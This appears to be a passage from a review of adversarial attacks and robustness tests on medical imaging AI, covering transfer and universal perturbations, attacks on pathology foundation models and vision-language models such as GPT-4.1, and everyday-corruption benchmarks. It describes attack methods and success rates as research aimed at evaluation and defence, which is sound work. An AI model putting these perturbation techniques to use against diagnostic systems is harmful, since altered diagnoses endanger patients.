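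The team set test images aside and split the rest by patient into two halves. They trained the target on one half and the substitute on either the same half or the other. The attacker could not send images to the target. Epsilon was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over both designs and two attacks (the one-step method and PGD).

| Target and substitute | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
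|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design, same half | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs, same half | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random start, same design, same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random start, different designs, same half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
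| Both random start, same design, different halves | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random start, different designs, different halves | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pre-training made the eye models far more vulnerable. The attack completely reversed the pre-trained target's ranking of patients, while the target with a random start fell only to 0.44. Pre-training increased vulnerability less on X-rays and reduced it on lymph node images. Its benefit to clean performance followed the same order, with gains of 0.08 on eye photographs, 0.03 on X-rays and none on lymph node images. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network that gains more from pre-training also keeps more of what it learned from everyday photographs, and so stays closer to other pre-trained networks. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and the opposite effect on lymph node images disappeared when the team trained the targets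 on far fewer images.

A pre-trained eye model kept an AUC of 0.80 when the attack images were made using a substitute model with the same design but random starting weights. This gives developers little protection, because the attacker chooses the substitute and can download the same public starting weights that the eye model used.

Training the substitute on different patients from the target's also weakened the attack, even though both sets of images came from the same collection. On lymph node images, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67. On eye images, the AUC rose further, from 0.56 to 0.75, when the substitute had only half as many images from the other half of the collection. A hospital's private scans probably differ more from public ones than two random halves of one dataset differ from each other, so the experiment may understate how much private data protects a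 model. Earlier transfer tests on medical models, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues, trained the substitute on the target's own training data, which is close to the best case for the attacker.

Some models trained on small datasets were barely affected by the attacks. A lymph node model trained from random weights on a tenth of the usual images had an AUC of 0.81, and an attack made with a substitute model of the same design lowered it only to 0.78. But the eye model trained this way had an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack, so it had little diagnostic ability to lose. A pre-trained eye model reached 0.88 on the same small dataset, and the attack cut that to 0.13.

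The study includes the control that the 2018 experiment lacked. The team shuffled each perturbation's values to random positions, which kept their sizes but destroyed the pattern. At an epsilon of 0.02, the one-step attack lowered the AUC on eye photographs from 0.86 to 0.44, while its shuffled version lowered it only to 0.85. At an epsilon of 0.06, the shuffled version lowered the AUC to 0.73, so image degradation explains part of the damage there.

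Iterative attacks also lost their usual advantage over one-step attacks. On eye photographs at an epsilon of 0.02, the one-step method lowered the target's AUC to 0.44, while PGD lowered it only to 0.56. PGD's extra steps may fit the perturbation to details of the substitute that the target doesn't share.

Bortsova and colleagues chose a perturbation size of 2.5 grey levels because larger changes were easy to see. Even then, the lead authors could faintly see the change on X-rays, though it was almost invisible on the other images. They judged this only by eye, so they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. Ma and colleagues had concluded that medical models are especially easy to attack. Bortsova and colleagues question this, at least for attackers without access to the model, because their own perturbations became visible before reaching full strength.

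### One pattern for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the diagnosis on many different images, so the attacker doesn't need to see a patient's scan in advance. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such patterns on three tasks: distinguishing seven kinds of skin lesion (3,015 test images); distinguishing four retinal conditions on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section (3,360 images); and finding pneumonia on chest X-rays (540 images). They used seven network designs, all pre-trained on everyday photographs, and first computed the patterns with full access to each model.

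They capped the pattern's size at 4% of the average image's size for skin images and X-rays, and at 6% for OCT scans. When they measured size by the largest change to a single pixel, the caps were about 9.5 grey levels for skin images, 10 for X-rays and 15 for OCT scans, several times the limit in Bortsova's experiment. They call the changes almost imperceptible, based on example images.

At these sizes, one pattern changed the diagnosis of an Inception-v3 network on 90.0% of skin images, 73.9% of OCT scans and 79.8% of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed 11.8%, 3.4% and 3.0%. These rates count any change from the model's earlier answer, so a lower rate does not always mean a more robust model. The pattern changed only about 50% of X-ray diagnoses by two older designs, VGG16 and VGG19, because it made them call most X-rays normal and half the test patients were healthy. Both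 models had still lost nearly all their diagnostic value.

Targeted patterns, which push every image towards one chosen diagnosis, also worked. With Euclidean size capped at 2%, one pattern made Inception-v3 label 94.4% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under a random pattern. Another made it call 96.1% of X-rays normal. Since half of the 540 X-rays showed pneumonia, the model must have called at least 92% of the pneumonia cases normal. The melanoma pattern computed for VGG16 was less effective, succeeding on only 40.4% of images.

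These patterns worked across patients but mostly did not transfer to other models. An untargeted pattern computed on Inception-v3 changed the diagnoses made by models with other designs on about 45% of skin images, 10% of X-rays and 2% of OCT scans. Targeted patterns did no better on those models than no attack at all. Hirano and colleagues note that patterns transferred much better in earlier work on everyday photographs, and suggest that medical tasks differ because they have fewer classes and often use greyscale images.

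The team also tried adversarial training. They computed ten patterns against the model, added them to half of the training images, trained for five more passes and then attacked the retrained model with a new pattern. They repeated the cycle five times. Clean accuracy didn't suffer, but the benefit was uneven:

| Task | Diagnoses changed before | Diagnoses changed after |
|---|---|---|
| OCT scans | 70.2% | 13.1% |
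| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin images | 92.2% | 82.1% |

The X-ray figure overstates how well the defence works, because the retrained model labelled most attacked X-rays as normal. After retraining, targeted patterns no longer made the chosen diagnosis more common on OCT scans or X-rays. On skin images, the melanoma pattern still succeeded about 30% of the time, down from about 95% before retraining.

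### Pathology foundation models

A pathology foundation model learns from a very large number of microscope images and turns each new image into a list of numbers, called features. Developers then train a small classifier on those features for a particular task. Products built on the same foundation model can therefore share its weaknesses.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would disrupt many of these models. They tested seven, all vision transformers: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. Virchow2 and H-optimus-1 are the successors to Virchow and H-optimus-0. The main task was to sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. The 7,180 test images came from 50 patients who had no images in the training set.

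The team computed a pattern that made an altered image's features as different as possible from the original's, rather than one that raised the classifier's loss. The pattern computed on UNI2-h lowered that model's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, about the same as guessing among nine types. It also worked on models that were not used to compute it, lowering accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath.

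The same pattern worked on other collections of tissue images. On six tumour types from a large public cancer archive, it lowered the models' accuracy by between 16 and 52 percentage points. It even worked on KimiaNet and CSCO, two pathology models with the older convolutional design. On images of lung and colon tissue, it lowered KimiaNet's accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% and CSCO's from 83.1% to 20.0%.

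This is much stronger transfer than Hirano and colleagues found. One reason may be that the pattern contains dark specks resembling cell nuclei, which Wang and colleagues argue every pathology model learns to pay attention to. But the change was also large, with a limit of 20 grey levels, eight times Bortsova's and twice what Hirano and colleagues allowed on X-rays. Wang and colleagues describe the altered bowel images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they support this with example images rather than a test of pathologists. They report "clear visual perturbations" on the images from the cancer archive.

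Random noise with the same 20-level limit barely affected any of the models, so the pattern mattered far more than the limit. This control is looser than Bortsova's shuffling because the noise shared only the pattern's limit, not its values.

There was a trade-off between how much damage an attack did to its target and how broadly it worked. Perturbations computed for individual images reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on those images to zero, but accuracy stayed at 95.0% when the same perturbations were applied to other images. A single pattern computed on several foundation models at once damaged models outside that group more evenly, but it harmed each model in the group less than a pattern made for that model alone.

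The damage was also smaller in systems that combine many image patches into a judgement about a whole slide. SlideChat, which answers written questions about slides, processes each patch with a pathology model called CONCH. A pattern computed on CONCH lowered SlideChat's overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. The largest reported drop, from 79.3% to 60.6%, was in predicting whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps decide treatment. Wang and colleagues consider these results compelling evidence that the disruption persists at slide level. However, the overall loss of five points is modest, especially since the pattern was computed with full access to SlideChat's image model.

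Two defences gave little protection. Smoothing the images removed most of the original pattern's effect, but it also removed detail that pathologists need, and a new pattern computed to account for the smoothing still worked. The second defence added "robustness tokens", extra learned inputs meant to stabilise a model's features. These raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and they lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

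### Models that answer in words

In a vision-language model, an image encoder converts the image into features, and a language model writes the answer from them. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder. CLIP is a family of public encoders trained to match images with captions. An attacker can use a public encoder to compute a perturbation that may also work against the full model.

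Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, found that their attack worked better when they computed it on the same encoder the target model used. They asked LLaVA, an open model built on one version of CLIP, to describe everyday photographs. When they computed the attack on that version, 55.4% of LLaVA's descriptions no longer fitted the picture, as judged by another AI model. The figure was 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder and 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions.

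For the medical part of their study, they altered only 100 chest X-rays, split evenly among four categories (normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity), and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis. They report an attack success rate of 61%. In the example they print, the model correctly answered "lung opacity" for the original image, but answered "COVID-19" for the altered one and described findings to match. It expressed high confidence both times.

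Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy for the unaltered X-rays, so the 61% may include patients whom GPT-4.1 would have misdiagnosed anyway. They also list "success rates" for images with no attack, such as 2.2% for GPT-4o on simple photographs, which suggests that they counted ordinary mistakes as successes. A general-purpose model could make many more mistakes when sorting X-rays into four overlapping lung categories.

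Some pixels can also change by more than the stated limit of 8 grey levels, because that limit is an average over the image and the method gives more of it to the regions that matter most to the caption. Zhang and colleagues assessed visibility with similarity formulas, not with human viewers.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, ran a larger test on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs, mammograms and ultrasound. Their attack tries to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area by altering only the background. They used four CLIP encoders to compute changes of at most 16 grey levels, then tested the altered images on two general open models (InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL), two medical ones (BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two commercial ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

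For the main measure, a language model compared each system's answers before and after the attack and scored how far the medical findings had shifted, with higher scores for plausible but different diagnoses. This score doesn't measure how often the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one. On chest X-rays, the average scores out of 1 were 0.80 for BioMedLlama-Vision, 0.73 for InternVL, 0.71 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.38 for MedVLM-R1. The scores for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision on ultrasound appear under the heading "predicted", so they may be estimates.

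Ghosh and colleagues did count wrong answers in a side test on 100 chest X-rays, where the attack succeeded against BioMedLlama-Vision more than 90% of the time. Specialised medical training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. The team attributes the lower scores of MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to their step-by-step reasoning, but the models also differ in their image encoders, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

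In a test by Ghosh and colleagues, three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images on a five-point scale, where 5 meant indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeably altered but still readable. The average was 3.5, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. Lowering the limit to 4 grey levels made the changes harder to see but also weakened the attack, and the score for Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 0.74 to 0.43.

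OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which neither study tested. Newer models are not necessarily harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders together to alter everyday photographs, which made 80.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions wrong, 81.7% of those from the much later GPT-5.4, and 66.8% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### What secrecy protects

Keeping a model's weights private prevents full-access attacks unless the weights leak, but it protects less against transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model. If the developer started from public weights, used a popular design and trained on a public dataset, an outsider has most of what they need to build a close substitute. Perturbations computed on public encoders changed the answers of the commercial vision-language models, even though the researchers had no access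 to those models' weights.

Keeping a model's weights secret also does not stop an attacker who can send it many images and read its scores. The few-pixel attacks by Tsai and colleagues used only output probabilities. Limiting queries and hiding scores would make such attacks harder, but neither would stop a transfer attack, which needs no queries. Some potential attackers already use the system. Bortsova and colleagues are particularly concerned about users with a financial motive to change a diagnosis, such as healthcare providers seeking higher insurance payments.

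They advise developers to withhold the network design, the starting weights and the training data, but to publish how they evaluated the system and on what data, so that others can check its safety. They also suggest using custom designs and private training images in addition to explicit defences, but only where they don't reduce performance much. Hirano and colleagues doubt that developers can keep models closed in practice, because medical images are scarce and hospitals need to pool their work to build accurate models.

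Giving up standard parts can also make a model worse at diagnosis. In Bortsova's eye experiment, starting from random weights instead of pre-trained ones made the model much harder to attack using a similar substitute model. But it also lowered the AUC on unaltered photographs from 0.94 to 0.86, a loss that would affect patients even if no one attacked the system.

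## Tests with random noise and everyday image changes

Medical images can change without an attack, for example when a patient moves, a technician lowers the radiation dose, a phone camera shifts the colours, or software compresses the file. Researchers simulate these corruptions on images with a known diagnosis, usually in steps from mild to severe, and record how the model's answers change. They don't use the model's gradients to choose the corruptions, so the results are a better guide to routine use than the results of an attack.

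Most of the simulations are simple. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel, and its standard deviation, σ, sets the strength. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A brightness change raises or lowers all the pixel values, and a rotation moves the pixels to new positions.

Epsilon is a poor measure of how severe these changes are. Rotating a photograph of a mole by 90 degrees can change some pixels by 100 grey levels or more without removing any medical information, while a mild blur can erase a fine detail with much smaller pixel changes. Benchmarks therefore tend to grade each corruption by its own setting, such as degrees of rotation, or by how similar the result looks to the original.

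### Flip probability

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, built a benchmark of this kind from three public image collections. It has 14 types of change, including brightness, rotation, scaling, and several kinds of blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. They used it to test three existing designs: a melanoma classifier called IPMI2019-AttnMel, an Inception-v3 network for diabetic retinopathy, and CheXNet, a classifier for 14 conditions on chest X-rays.

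Each test item is a sequence of frames. The first frame is the original image, and each later one differs slightly from the one before. Flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's diagnosis changes:

$$FP = \frac{1}{r(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

Here r is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, and f(x) is the model's diagnosis of frame x. The bracketed term is 1 when two neighbouring frames get different diagnoses and 0 otherwise. In the noise sequences, the later frames are separate noisy copies of the original rather than steps in a gradual progression.

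The melanoma classifier had a flip probability of 9.52%, the retinopathy network 12.36% and CheXNet 38.09%. Xu and colleagues' example frames run from 0 to 20. In a sequence of that length, these rates would mean about two changes of diagnosis for the melanoma classifier and between seven and eight for CheXNet.

The CheXNet figure of 38.09% is hard to interpret. The paper's table gives it as the result for the whole benchmark, but the text gives it for the scaling sequences alone. CheXNet can also report several conditions at once, so if any change to its list counted as a flip, it had many more ways to flip than a model that chooses between melanoma and a harmless mole.

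Flip probability measures how often a model's diagnosis changes between consecutive frames, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. A model that goes wrong at the second of 21 frames and stays wrong has a flip probability of only 5%, while one that wavers between two diagnoses on a borderline image has a much higher one. A model that gives every image the same diagnosis has a flip probability of zero. This makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that adversarial training lowered the three flip probabilities to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. Xu and colleagues report the retrained models' accuracy on attacked images, which was only 31.1% for the retinopathy network, but not on unaltered ones. The flip probabilities may therefore have fallen partly because the models had become less responsive to the image in general.

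The team also ran five standard networks on the melanoma images and reported their flip probabilities relative to the melanoma classifier's. The last column below shows these as ordinary percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 4/255 | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 83.4% | 52.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet50 | 83.6% | 36.2% | 1.1% |
| ResNet101 | 84.4% | 25.3% | 2.0% |
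| ResNet152 | 85.5% | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.3% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| IPMI2019-AttnMel | 87.5% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The networks that did worst under attack also tended to flip their predictions most under everyday changes, so the two weaknesses may be related. Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness falls as networks become larger and more accurate. The three ResNets fit this pattern, but Inception-v3 had the lowest accuracy of the six on unaltered images and the second-highest flip probability. Six networks tested on one collection are too few to settle whether the conclusion holds.

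Two of the 14 changes, snow and spatter, come from a benchmark for everyday photographs. Snow does not appear in X-ray images, so an average that includes it only roughly indicates how a model would perform in a hospital.

### Artefacts specific to each kind of scan

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the changes more specific to medical imaging. Their benchmark has 40 types of perturbation. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and rotation. The other 28 each imitate a problem with one of eight kinds of imaging, such as streaks from metal implants on CT, ghost images on MRI, acoustic shadows on ultrasound or uneven staining of tissue slides.

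For each type of change, a program searched for the setting that gave a chosen similarity score (SSIM, where 1 means identical). The mildest of the five levels has a score between 0.90 and 0.98, and the most severe between 0.50 and 0.59. Most of these changes are much larger than the ones attackers use. The attacked images of Paschali and colleagues would score 0.98 or higher. A radiologist might also struggle with the most severe changes, but the benchmark has no human readers for comparison. The same level is also not equally harmful for every type of change, because a sideways shift lowers SSIM even when the image is still perfectly readable.

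The team tested three medical vision-language models (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5) and two general ones (Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini). One task was visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about a scan. In the paper's main result, performance dropped by under 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

These percentages are relative to each model's accuracy on unaltered images. Gemini's accuracy fell from 67.0% to about 31% on perturbed images, a loss of 36.1 percentage points, or 54%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 50.0% to about 44%, a loss of about 6 points, or 12%. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. Gemini therefore went from being the most accurate model to scoring well below GPT-4o-mini.

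Gemini's fall is oddly large. Cui and colleagues report that the most damaging perturbations for question answering, two kinds of blur, lower scores by about 8 points each. This ranking of perturbations probably leaves Gemini out, because Gemini's overall loss alone would add about 7 points to a five-model average for a typical perturbation, and the average for the most damaging ones would very likely be higher than 8. The paper does not explain why Gemini lost so much more than the other models. Possible causes include refusals and badly formatted answers as well as misread images. GPT-4o-mini held up fairly well, so the 54% is not a safe estimate for general-purpose models as a group. Google and OpenAI have also since released much newer models.

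Results on the other tasks varied widely. In visual grounding, the model has to draw a box around the structure that a question is about. MedGemma's success rate fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma-1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%. Compression lowered success rates by 32.9 points and Gaussian noise by 32.6. Both MedGemma models had been fine-tuned for this task with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The general models had no such training and scored at most 10% even on unaltered images.

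Caption scores, by contrast, barely changed. BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a caption shares with a reference caption, fell by less than 0.025 under every perturbation. This is weak evidence of safety, because a caption that changes "no effusion" to "small effusion" keeps most of its words but reverses the finding.

Cui and colleagues also tested two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which outline a tumour or organ instead of naming a disease. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. The average score fell only slightly, from 0.025 for models with all their weights fine-tuned to 0.048 for those fine-tuned with LoRA. Scores fell least on brain MRI (0.019) and most on endoscopy (0.050). Nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations were specific to one kind of imaging, such as motion during a retinal scan, so a benchmark with only general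 noise and blur would have missed many of these.

### Repeat photographs of the same mole

Simulated image changes may be unrealistic. Repeated photographs from skin clinics offer a more direct test, because clinics often photograph a mole several times in one visit and the true diagnosis can't change between photographs.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles and found that they matched dermatologists on standard measures. They then tested their main model on repeat photographs of lesions from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. For 24 of 79 lesions (30%), the model classified at least one photograph as melanoma and at least one other as harmless. The photographs of a lesion could differ in angle and magnification, so some of the changes were not small, but the examples in the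 paper look much alike.

In a second test, the team altered single photographs by rotating or mirroring them or changing their brightness or contrast. This changed the diagnosis for 16 of 101 lesions from the same hospital. Across all the test collections, between 6.5% and 22% of lesions got a wrong answer on either the original or an altered version, but not both.

The median shift in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 1.4 percentage points. But the team set the cut-off for a melanoma decision at 20.9%, so that the model would catch as many melanomas as dermatologists did, and a lesion at 20% would cross the cut-off with a shift of one percentage point. Many of the changed decisions were probably borderline cases like this, although one of the printed examples is a melanoma that the model missed after an ordinary change to the image.

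The training images already included rotated, brightened and otherwise altered copies, so Young and colleagues were surprised that this did not protect the model. They suggest the copies covered too few of the possible changes. Averaging the model's answers over several altered copies of each test image did not improve its AUC.

Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues, a German-led group, found the same weakness in three common network designs. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, they tested the networks on artificial rotations and zooms and on repeat photographs of the same lesions, and all three designs were brittle on both. The team tried three remedies: training on more altered copies, averaging over altered copies at test time, and anti-aliasing, which smooths the network's internal signals before shrinking them. These helped with the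 artificial changes but made only a minor difference with the real photographs, so a model that passes a test with digital rotations may still be brittle in a clinic.

The group later published a test set so that others could check their own models. Maron, Schlager and colleagues, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, started from 319 images of biopsied lesions, 194 of them melanomas. One altered set imitates poor image quality, and another is used to measure stability under small changes. The correct diagnoses are secret, so developers must submit their results for scoring and cannot tune a model to the answers. All four networks the team tested were susceptible to both kinds of change.

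According to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), Xinyi Du-Harpur of King's College London and colleagues altered the colour balance or rotation of skin images until a network misclassified them. They described both methods as new types of adversarial attack. The experiment falls between an attack and a test of everyday changes, because any camera can produce a colour shift, but searching for the shift that causes an error will find failures that might rarely occur with an ordinary camera. Their more relevant finding for routine use was that accuracy depended on whether the photograph came from an iPhone, a Samsung device or a digital camera, which they attributed partly to colour balance.

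Better equipment seems to help. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial product certified in Europe, on 2,744 images of 385 lesions. They took all the images with the same specialised camera under standard conditions and varied only the zoom, the rotation and the moment of capture. The product had an AUC of 0.947 on the first image of each lesion. Its malignancy score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by 0.102 on average between images of the same lesion, and its diagnosis changed for 7.5% of the images.

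Zimmermann and colleagues call this high robustness, and Young and colleagues call their own results a gap in readiness. The two sets of figures are closer than they look, because they count different things. The 7.5% is the chance of a change for one further image, while the 30% is the share of lesions with any disagreement among all their photographs. Zimmermann's lesions had about seven images each. If each of the six later images had an independent 7.5% chance of disagreeing with the first, the share of lesions with at least one disagreement would be

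$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^6 \approx 0.37$$

The true share is probably well below 37%, because a few borderline lesions likely account for many of the changes. Still, the calculation shows that a reassuring rate per image can mean a worrying rate per patient.

One clinical study guarded against such flips by requiring repeated high scores. ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* holds images from this study of two commercial networks, in which clinicians photographed each of 116 lesions five times in a row. They took a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a network gave two consecutive high scores. This rule can also delay a correct warning if the network's score for a real melanoma changes from one photo to the next.

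### Noise from the scanner

Noise in X-ray and CT images comes from chance variation in the number of photons the detector counts at each pixel. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N, so the noise relative to the signal is about 1/√N. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore doubles the relative noise. Hospitals have to weigh the safety of a lower dose against a grainier image.

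Most robustness tests add computer-generated noise to finished images rather than varying the radiation dose. This noise usually has the same strength everywhere and is unrelated between neighbouring pixels. In real CT images, however, the reconstruction software spreads each detector's error across many pixels, sometimes as visible streaks. A good result with added noise is encouraging but does not show that a model would work at half the dose.

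With that caveat, some models tolerate a lot of noise. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* describes a network that classified retinal OCT scans with 98.39% accuracy. Gaussian noise with a σ of up to 0.05 lowered this by at most 0.07%. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, several times the limit in most of the attacks that reduce accuracy to zero. No condition tested, including blur and brightness changes, changed accuracy by more than about 0.36%. These are net changes, so any errors the noise corrected would offset new ones it caused. There can't have been many such corrections, because accuracy was already so close to 100%.

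Noise in OCT images is mostly speckle, a grainy pattern that is stronger where the signal is stronger, so plain Gaussian noise is an imperfect substitute here too.

Other classifiers are less stable, particularly when several problems occur together. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, each of five perturbations had a 50% chance of affecting any test image, so the average image had two or three and only about 3% had none. The researchers trained ten network designs on chest X-rays, once with unaltered images and once with half of the images perturbed. On the perturbed test images, the second version misclassified 9.86% fewer of the images on average. The paper's p-value of 0.000977 (1 in 1,024) implies that all ten designs improved, because a one-sided test of this kind with ten pairs gives a value that low only when every pair improves.

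### Random and computed changes of equal size

Comparing perturbations of the same size is the fairest way to isolate the effect of their pattern. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes, and Hirano and colleagues used random patterns as large as their universal perturbations. In both studies, the computed pattern did far more damage than the shuffled or random one.

Hirano's targeted patterns produced the attacker's chosen label more often than random patterns of the same Euclidean size. The table gives the share of images that received that label, first under the targeted pattern and then under the random one. For the retinal images, the chosen label is choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels.

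| Network | Skin: "melanoma" | Retina: "neovascularisation" | X-ray: "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 94.4% / 12.2% | 95.9% / 24.8% | 96.1% / 52.8% |
| VGG16 | 40.4% / 8.3% | 97.7% / 24.9% | 95.6% / 50.2% |
| VGG19 | 64.6% / 8.7% | 97.5% / 24.9% | 97.6% / 51.7% |
| ResNet50 | 92.4% / 11.8% | 98.5% / 24.5% | 95.7% / 53.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 97.3% / 16.1% | 96.2% / 24.7% | 98.3% / 53.1% |

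Half of the X-rays were normal, and under random patterns the models called between 50% and 54% of them normal. They gave about a quarter of the retinal scans the label chosen for each network, out of four possible labels. Random noise left the mix of diagnoses roughly correct, while the computed patterns pushed nearly every scan toward a single diagnosis. Even the least effective computed pattern in the table, VGG16's for melanoma, succeeded almost five times as often as a random one.

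*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same contrast on individual chest X-rays. Random noise moved the model's predictions up or down with no consistent direction. This fits the mathematics of models with many inputs, in which small random effects mostly cancel out. The finding is more useful than the paper's heatmaps, which are only illustrations. In one example, the heatmap still highlighted the key regions of a noisy X-ray, but highlighted other areas after an attack on that noisy image.

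### From the size of an artefact to clinical danger

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, a one-step attack sharply lowered a DenseNet121's accuracy by changing pixels by up to 2.1% of the intensity range. The paper states that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and poor network transmission cause changes of similar size. It infers from size alone that clinical systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone" in routine use.

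The claim about size is plausible, but the two works cited for it are poor support because neither is a study of how much scanners or compression change an image. One is about defending systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. The other, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, surveys attacks and tests five skin-cancer networks against AutoAttack.

Even if the sizes do match, the changes may not be equally dangerous. In every equal-size comparison above, the pattern of a change mattered far more than its size. Rotation changes pixels by far more than 2.1% of the range, yet the commercial skin classifier kept its diagnosis for most rotated images.

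The 150 X-rays on which the model scored 89.3% came from real equipment, so they already contained whatever noise and compression that equipment and its software had introduced. If ordinary artefacts of this size could make accuracy collapse, the model should already have scored poorly on these "clean" images. But the training images came from the same collection, so the model had learned from images with similar artefacts. A hospital with a different scanner could still see worse results.

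Random noise is an imperfect model of artefacts. JPEG compression removes fine texture in a regular way, and a miscalibrated scanner shifts every image in the same direction. These changes do not cancel out as random noise does, and one could happen to resemble a pattern to which the model is sensitive. Tests show that this concern is real. Cui and colleagues measured large losses under compression on a task that required precise locations, and results also differed between phone cameras.

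The paper's conclusion may therefore be partly right for some models, but its experiment is not enough to establish that. The missing test would be easy to run, because the code and X-rays are public. Someone could save the same 150 X-rays at several levels of JPEG compression, measure the largest pixel change at each level, and compare the number of flips with the numbers caused by random noise and by the attack at the same size.

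## Mathematical explanations

Computed changes to an image reduce a model's accuracy far more than random changes of the same size. Much of this gap comes from adding up many small numbers, as can be seen in a model far simpler than a neural network.

### Adding up 150,528 small changes

Take a model that scores a 224 by 224 colour image by multiplying each of its 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. A positive score means "disease". Suppose every weight is either +m or −m. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by

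$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

An attacker who may change each pixel value by one grey level (an epsilon of 1/255) lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. All n = 150,528 changes then reduce the score, which falls by n × m/255, or about 590m, where m is the average size of a weight. If the direction is chosen at random for each value, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √n × m/255, or 1.5m. The attacker's change therefore moves the score √n, or 388, times as far as a random change of the same size per pixel. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the ratio is only 55.

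Whether a fall of 590m flips the diagnosis depends on how far the score was from zero. Positive and negative contributions cancel in ordinary images, so actual scores can cover a much narrower range than the 150,528m possible in principle. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would typically vary by only about 97m. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so this is a rough guide.

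The computed change has the largest advantage over random signs when all the weights are equal. In general, the computed change moves the score by epsilon times the sum of the weights' absolute values, while random signs typically move it by epsilon times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If a model relied equally on just 100 pixel values and ignored the rest, the computed change would move the score about 10 times as far as random signs typically would.

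A deep network is nonlinear, but for small changes to an image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. The steep loss surfaces that Ma and colleagues found around medical images correspond to large weights, and so to a large m. Steepness makes the model more sensitive to both computed and random changes. It therefore helps explain why a computed change with a small epsilon is enough to alter the diagnosis, but not why random noise of the same size usually doesn't alter it.

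### The two-ball model

The linear calculation deals with one image at a time. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) models a whole population of images. In this model, a classifier is almost always right and random noise almost never affects it, yet nearly every image is vulnerable to a small computed change.

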